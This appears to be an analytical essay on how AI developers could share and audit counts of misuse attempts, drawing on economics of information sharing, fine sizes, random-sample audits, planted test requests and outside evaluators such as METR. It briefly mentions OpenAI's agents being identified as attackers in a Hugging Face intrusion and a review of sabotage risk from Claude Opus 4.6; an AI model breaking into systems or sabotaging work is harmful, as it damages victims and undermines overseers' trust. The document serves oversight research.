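Castiglionesi, Li and Ma (2015), in *Bank Information Sharing and Liquidity Risk*, asked when a bank would truthfully report a borrower's history if nobody could check it. In their model, a bank may suddenly need cash and have to sell its loans. Buyers pay more for a loan to someone with a clean record, so the bank is tempted to hide past defaults.

A bank reports defaults truthfully only under narrow conditions. The lending market has to be competitive, and the bank has to be able to charge a borrower with a known default more than it could if the default were secret. It can do this because rivals who learn about the default stop offering that borrower cheap loans. The extra income then helps offset the lower sale price that comes with reporting bad news. The paper is a preliminary draft with no data on actual banks, but its logic is useful. A developer earns nothing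 comparable by reporting a misuse attempt, so an information-sharing scheme has to reward honest reports or penalize false ones.

Developers required to pool incident counts might compete harder on detecting misuse, provided customers cared about it. *Information Sharing and Information Acquisition in Credit Markets*, by Karapetyan and Stacescu, describes a similar effect among banks. Once banks share verifiable facts, such as defaults, their remaining advantage lies in what they cannot easily pass on, such as an opinion of a manager's competence, so they invest more in learning it. Survey data from 24 countries fit this prediction, although the measures were indirect: how long banks took to approve loans and how leniently they treated missed payments.

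### Free-riding

Models of shared security information are less encouraging. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, considered two firms that each decide how much to spend on security and how much of what they learn to pass on. One of their formulas for the probability of a breach is:

1 ÷ ((own spending + 1) × (useful information received + 1))

Suppose a breach would cost a firm 100. Without information from its partner, the firm does best to spend 9 on security. Its chance of a breach is then 10%, so its total expected cost is 19 (9 + 10). If its partner shares information worth 3, the firm does best to spend only 4. Its chance of a breach falls to 5% and its total expected cost to 9 (4 + 5).

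Sharing has more than halved the firm's costs, but the firm now spends 4 on security instead of 9 and has less to share in return. Its partner would have been better off sharing nothing, so that the firm kept spending 9. Both firms can work this out in advance, so in the model, the only stable outcome when each firm chooses freely is that neither shares anything, even though both would gain if both shared.

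Gordon and colleagues propose charging each firm for its partner's actual losses and paying it a fixed subsidy equal to the average losses expected from that partner if everyone behaved well. Each firm then cares about its partner's breaches as much as its own. But the sharing body would have to verify every loss and know how security spending affects each firm's risk. Nobody knows how spending affects the risk of AI misuse, and many attempts cause no measurable loss.

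*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reaches nearly the opposite result by looking at customers. In its model, better security makes people more willing to buy from the whole industry and softens price competition. When one firm shares or invests more, the other responds by doing more too. Sharing is most valuable for large firms and where products are close substitutes, as many AI models are. Sharing can still hurt firms if the information leaks and damages their reputation.

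Which model fits AI better depends on how customers react to an incident. If a break-in by one developer's agent makes companies wary of all agents, every developer gains from helping the others prevent it. If customers switch to a rival instead, the rival gains from the incident. Gordon and colleagues left that possibility out and noted that it would be a further reason not to share. Both reactions seem likely. Both models also assume that firms may withhold information but never lie.

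### Comparing each report with the others

*Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) presents a model in which companies can lie. Each company holds some data and wants to know the overall average. It gains when its own estimate is accurate and when its rivals' estimates are wrong.

Suppose one of six companies has a true figure of 260 but reports 860. The group's average rises by 100. The liar knows to subtract 100, but the other five do not. As long as they give the average any weight, a bigger lie harms them more without harming the liar. The model therefore has no stable outcome in which every company keeps its distortions within limits.

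Dorner and colleagues' first remedy is a fine that grows with the distance between a company's report and the average:

fine = C × (report − average)²

The scheme pays the fines out to the other members, so honest companies neither gain nor lose on average. If everyone else is honest, a company's best choice is to be honest too once C is larger than 1 ÷ ((N − 1)² − 1), where N is the number of companies, or 1/24 for six companies. This assumes that companies value money and accuracy on the same scale. In simulations on handwriting and Twitter data, companies did best by adding almost no noise once the fine was large enough.

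The formula would work very badly if applied directly to misuse counts. The six developers reported an average of about 167 attempts. The developer that reported 420 is furthest from that average and would owe 58% of all the fines, largely because it has more users and better detectors. It could reduce its fines by reporting fewer attempts. Comparing rates would remove the effect of size, but developers with different products can have different rates for good reasons.

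The second remedy, which needs no money, is to give a company whose report looks suspicious a less accurate version of the result. Dorner and colleagues later found a gap in the proof while using a language model to help check it by computer. The gap is that a company that ignores the result loses nothing when it becomes less accurate. This is a serious weakness for a misuse count, because a developer that joined mainly to please regulators may never use the total.

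Later designs relax some of the assumptions. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the full distribution of a member's data with everyone else's, so the method works for text and images as well as for averages. It also addresses over-reporting, because rewarding members for quantity encourages them to make data up. In the paper's tests, participants who padded their data with AI-generated samples did worse than honest ones. But the method still assumes that all members draw their data from the same source, and six developers with different customers do not.

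All these comparisons also depend on most members being honest. If all six developers halved the counts they reported, their reports would agree as well as before. A scheme can avoid this by testing members against something outside the group. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) scores contributors on how much they improve predictions for a separate set of data. In its tests, contributors scored highest when their data was honest, although a cap on rewards let one kind of false data earn the same reward.

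### How large a penalty has to be

A fine deters lying only if the expected fine is larger than the gain from lying. If a developer gains $5 million by hiding incidents and has a 20% chance of getting caught, the fine must be more than $25 million ($5 million ÷ 0.2). At a 5% chance, it must be more than $100 million.

Mistaken findings raise the fine needed to deter lying. If auditors also wrongly accused an honest developer 2% of the time, lying would add only 18 percentage points to the chance of a fine, so the fine would have to exceed about $27.8 million. An honest developer would then face an expected fine of more than half a million dollars, and few companies would volunteer for that. A voluntary scheme will probably need smaller penalties and a higher chance of detection.

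### Drawing the sample

Auditors who have a complete list of the cases a developer should have reported can improve their chance of detecting withheld ones by checking a small random sample. If the developer withheld at least 10% of the cases, the chance that 29 randomly chosen cases were all reported is at most 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. A sample of 29 therefore has at least a 95% chance of including a withheld case. For the same chance, the auditors would need 59 cases if the developer withheld 5%, and 299 if it withheld 1%.

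Nobody has a complete list of the actual attempts. A developer that hides a case can also leave it out of the file it shows the auditor, so the auditor has to sample from unfiltered logs. The developer that reported 420 attempts had 600 million conversations that quarter, of which 600 were actual attempts. An auditor reading conversations at random would have to read about 29 million to find 29 attempts.

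A classifier would help the auditor find attempts. Suppose it flags one conversation in 10,000, or 60,000 in all, including 540 of the 600 attempts. The auditor could then expect to find 29 attempts by reading about 3,200 of the flagged conversations. The auditor should choose the classifier, because the developer's own would miss the same attempts it missed before.

Checking the conversations that the classifier flagged reveals little about those it did not flag. If the auditor reads 3,000 unflagged conversations and finds no misuse attempts, the true rate among them could still be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, 600 million conversations would include about 600,000 attempts. An auditor can use a small sample to show that a developer withheld cases its detectors should have found, but not to show that the reported total is complete.

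AI can do much of the reading, as Claude did in Anthropic's search for further break-ins. But a company that checks its own records with its own model is hardly independent, and an auditor who used a competitor's model would be sending customers' conversations to that competitor.

Over-reporting is much easier to audit, because the developer has to list the cases it claims. If at least 10% of them are padding, a random sample of 29 will probably include a padded case. A withheld or padded case doesn't prove intent, since an employee may have misread the definition. The auditor should look for a pattern before anyone discusses fines.

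### Reciprocity, test cases and victims

Reciprocity, which gives members access to shared data only if they contribute their own, can give outsiders a reason to join. *Information Sharing and Lender Specialization* (Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland, 2016) examined an American credit bureau for business loans that lenders joined at different times. Lenders used other members' data to enter new markets, but only after joining. Publishing an AI scheme's main totals would weaken this incentive, because outsiders could see them without joining. Reciprocity also checks only whether a member has submitted a report, so a member that understated its numbers would still qualify.

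The collector can use standard test cases to check whether members define an attempt the same way. It sends every member the same 50 written descriptions and asks which ones count as attempts. If five developers count about 40 and the sixth counts 22, the sixth is using a narrower definition, and the collector can find this out before any real figures arrive.

It can also plant misuse attempts in live traffic, which is one of the few ways to tell whether a developer failed to detect misuse or detected it and didn't report it. Suppose testers make 40 requests for ransomware through ordinary accounts, the developer's monitors catch 28, and its report includes 20. The 12 missed requests show how good the monitors are. The eight that the developer caught but didn't report are more serious.

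Developers would have an incentive to recognise the testers and treat them specially, so the collector would have to keep changing its accounts and methods. It would also have to subtract the planted cases from the totals. A developer could also train its monitors to catch known test requests without getting better at catching real criminals.

Victims' reports are a good way to check whether developers are reporting serious incidents. Hugging Face reported its intrusion before OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers, so a collector with both reports could have matched them. If no developer's report matched a victim's, the collector would have reason to call every member. But victims can miss a break-in, and some incidents, such as a refused request for ransomware, have no victim.

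### Evaluators inside the companies

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, including company computers, office space and internal tools. METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto publication, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

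Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, without revealing the removed information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs the company's approval to publish.

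In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a lot for an incident count, because a finding published after the quarterly total will get less attention.

Reuters reported that both companies had earlier sought much more control over what outside reviewers could publish. They also choose their own evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires evaluators to own no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially. This rule is sensible, but an evaluator that wants to stay may still hesitate to criticize the company harshly.

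METR's earlier work shows how an outside reviewer can make redactions less suspicious. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6 and accounted for all five redactions. It accepted Anthropic's label of intellectual property for most of them, but pointed out that one passage contained none and was only commercially sensitive. It thought publishing the passages would have disadvantaged Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though it qualified this judgment for one of them.

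METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. An auditor of incident counts could easily include a similar statement. Without one, readers cannot tell whether a redacted line hides a trade secret or 50 missing cases.

Six evaluators can check only some of a company's documents. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected to Anthropic's comparison of the six with the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, who have bigger teams and decades of practice. Krell expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with documents, and compared the likely result to security audits in which two people find real problems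 wherever they have time to look. When evaluators check a count of incidents, that is a reason to give them a random sample instead of letting them read whatever comes their way.

Scott Kupor, vice chair of the US government's Super Intelligence Force, said in October that it was considering how to verify companies' safety claims independently, MeriTalk reported. One possibility was for outside auditors to report to company boards while officials kept the power to check compliance.

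### Audits and confidentiality

METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the models are built. The evaluators can therefore examine safety incidents in tests and internal use fairly well, but they cannot count misuse attempts for themselves, because the evidence is in customers' conversations. They could still ask whether anyone had switched off a classifier, read the instructions given to the staff who label cases, and interview them. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews, which might reveal a deliberate undercount sooner than checking any sample of cases would.

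The exclusion for legal advice could become a loophole. If a company puts its lawyers in charge of investigating a break-in, much of the investigation may become privileged and hidden from the evaluators. Anthropic protects its model designs because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This separation protects secrets but makes it harder for an auditor to notice that two developers are describing the same incident differently.

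Audits also undo some of the secrecy described earlier. Even if members split their counts into shares so that nobody can read them, an auditor still has to compare each submitted count with the developer's files, and so learns the count. To keep it confidential, the auditor should publish only whether the submitted count was accurate to within, say, 10%.

Customers' privacy is harder to protect. An auditor had to read about 3,200 conversations to find the 29 attempts in the earlier example, and nearly all of those conversations belonged to people who had done nothing wrong. Removing names helps, but people tell chatbots other things that identify them. Developers that delete old conversations to protect their users also delete the evidence an auditor would need.

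As a compromise, the auditor could pick the sample and have the developer's own staff read it, after first mixing in 40 invented misuse attempts. If the staff label 38 of them correctly, their verdict on the real conversations is probably sound, and no outsider has read a customer's messages. If they label only 25 correctly, the auditor has grounds to ask for a closer look. Dishonest staff who could recognise the invented attempts would still pass, so the auditor would have to make them realistic.
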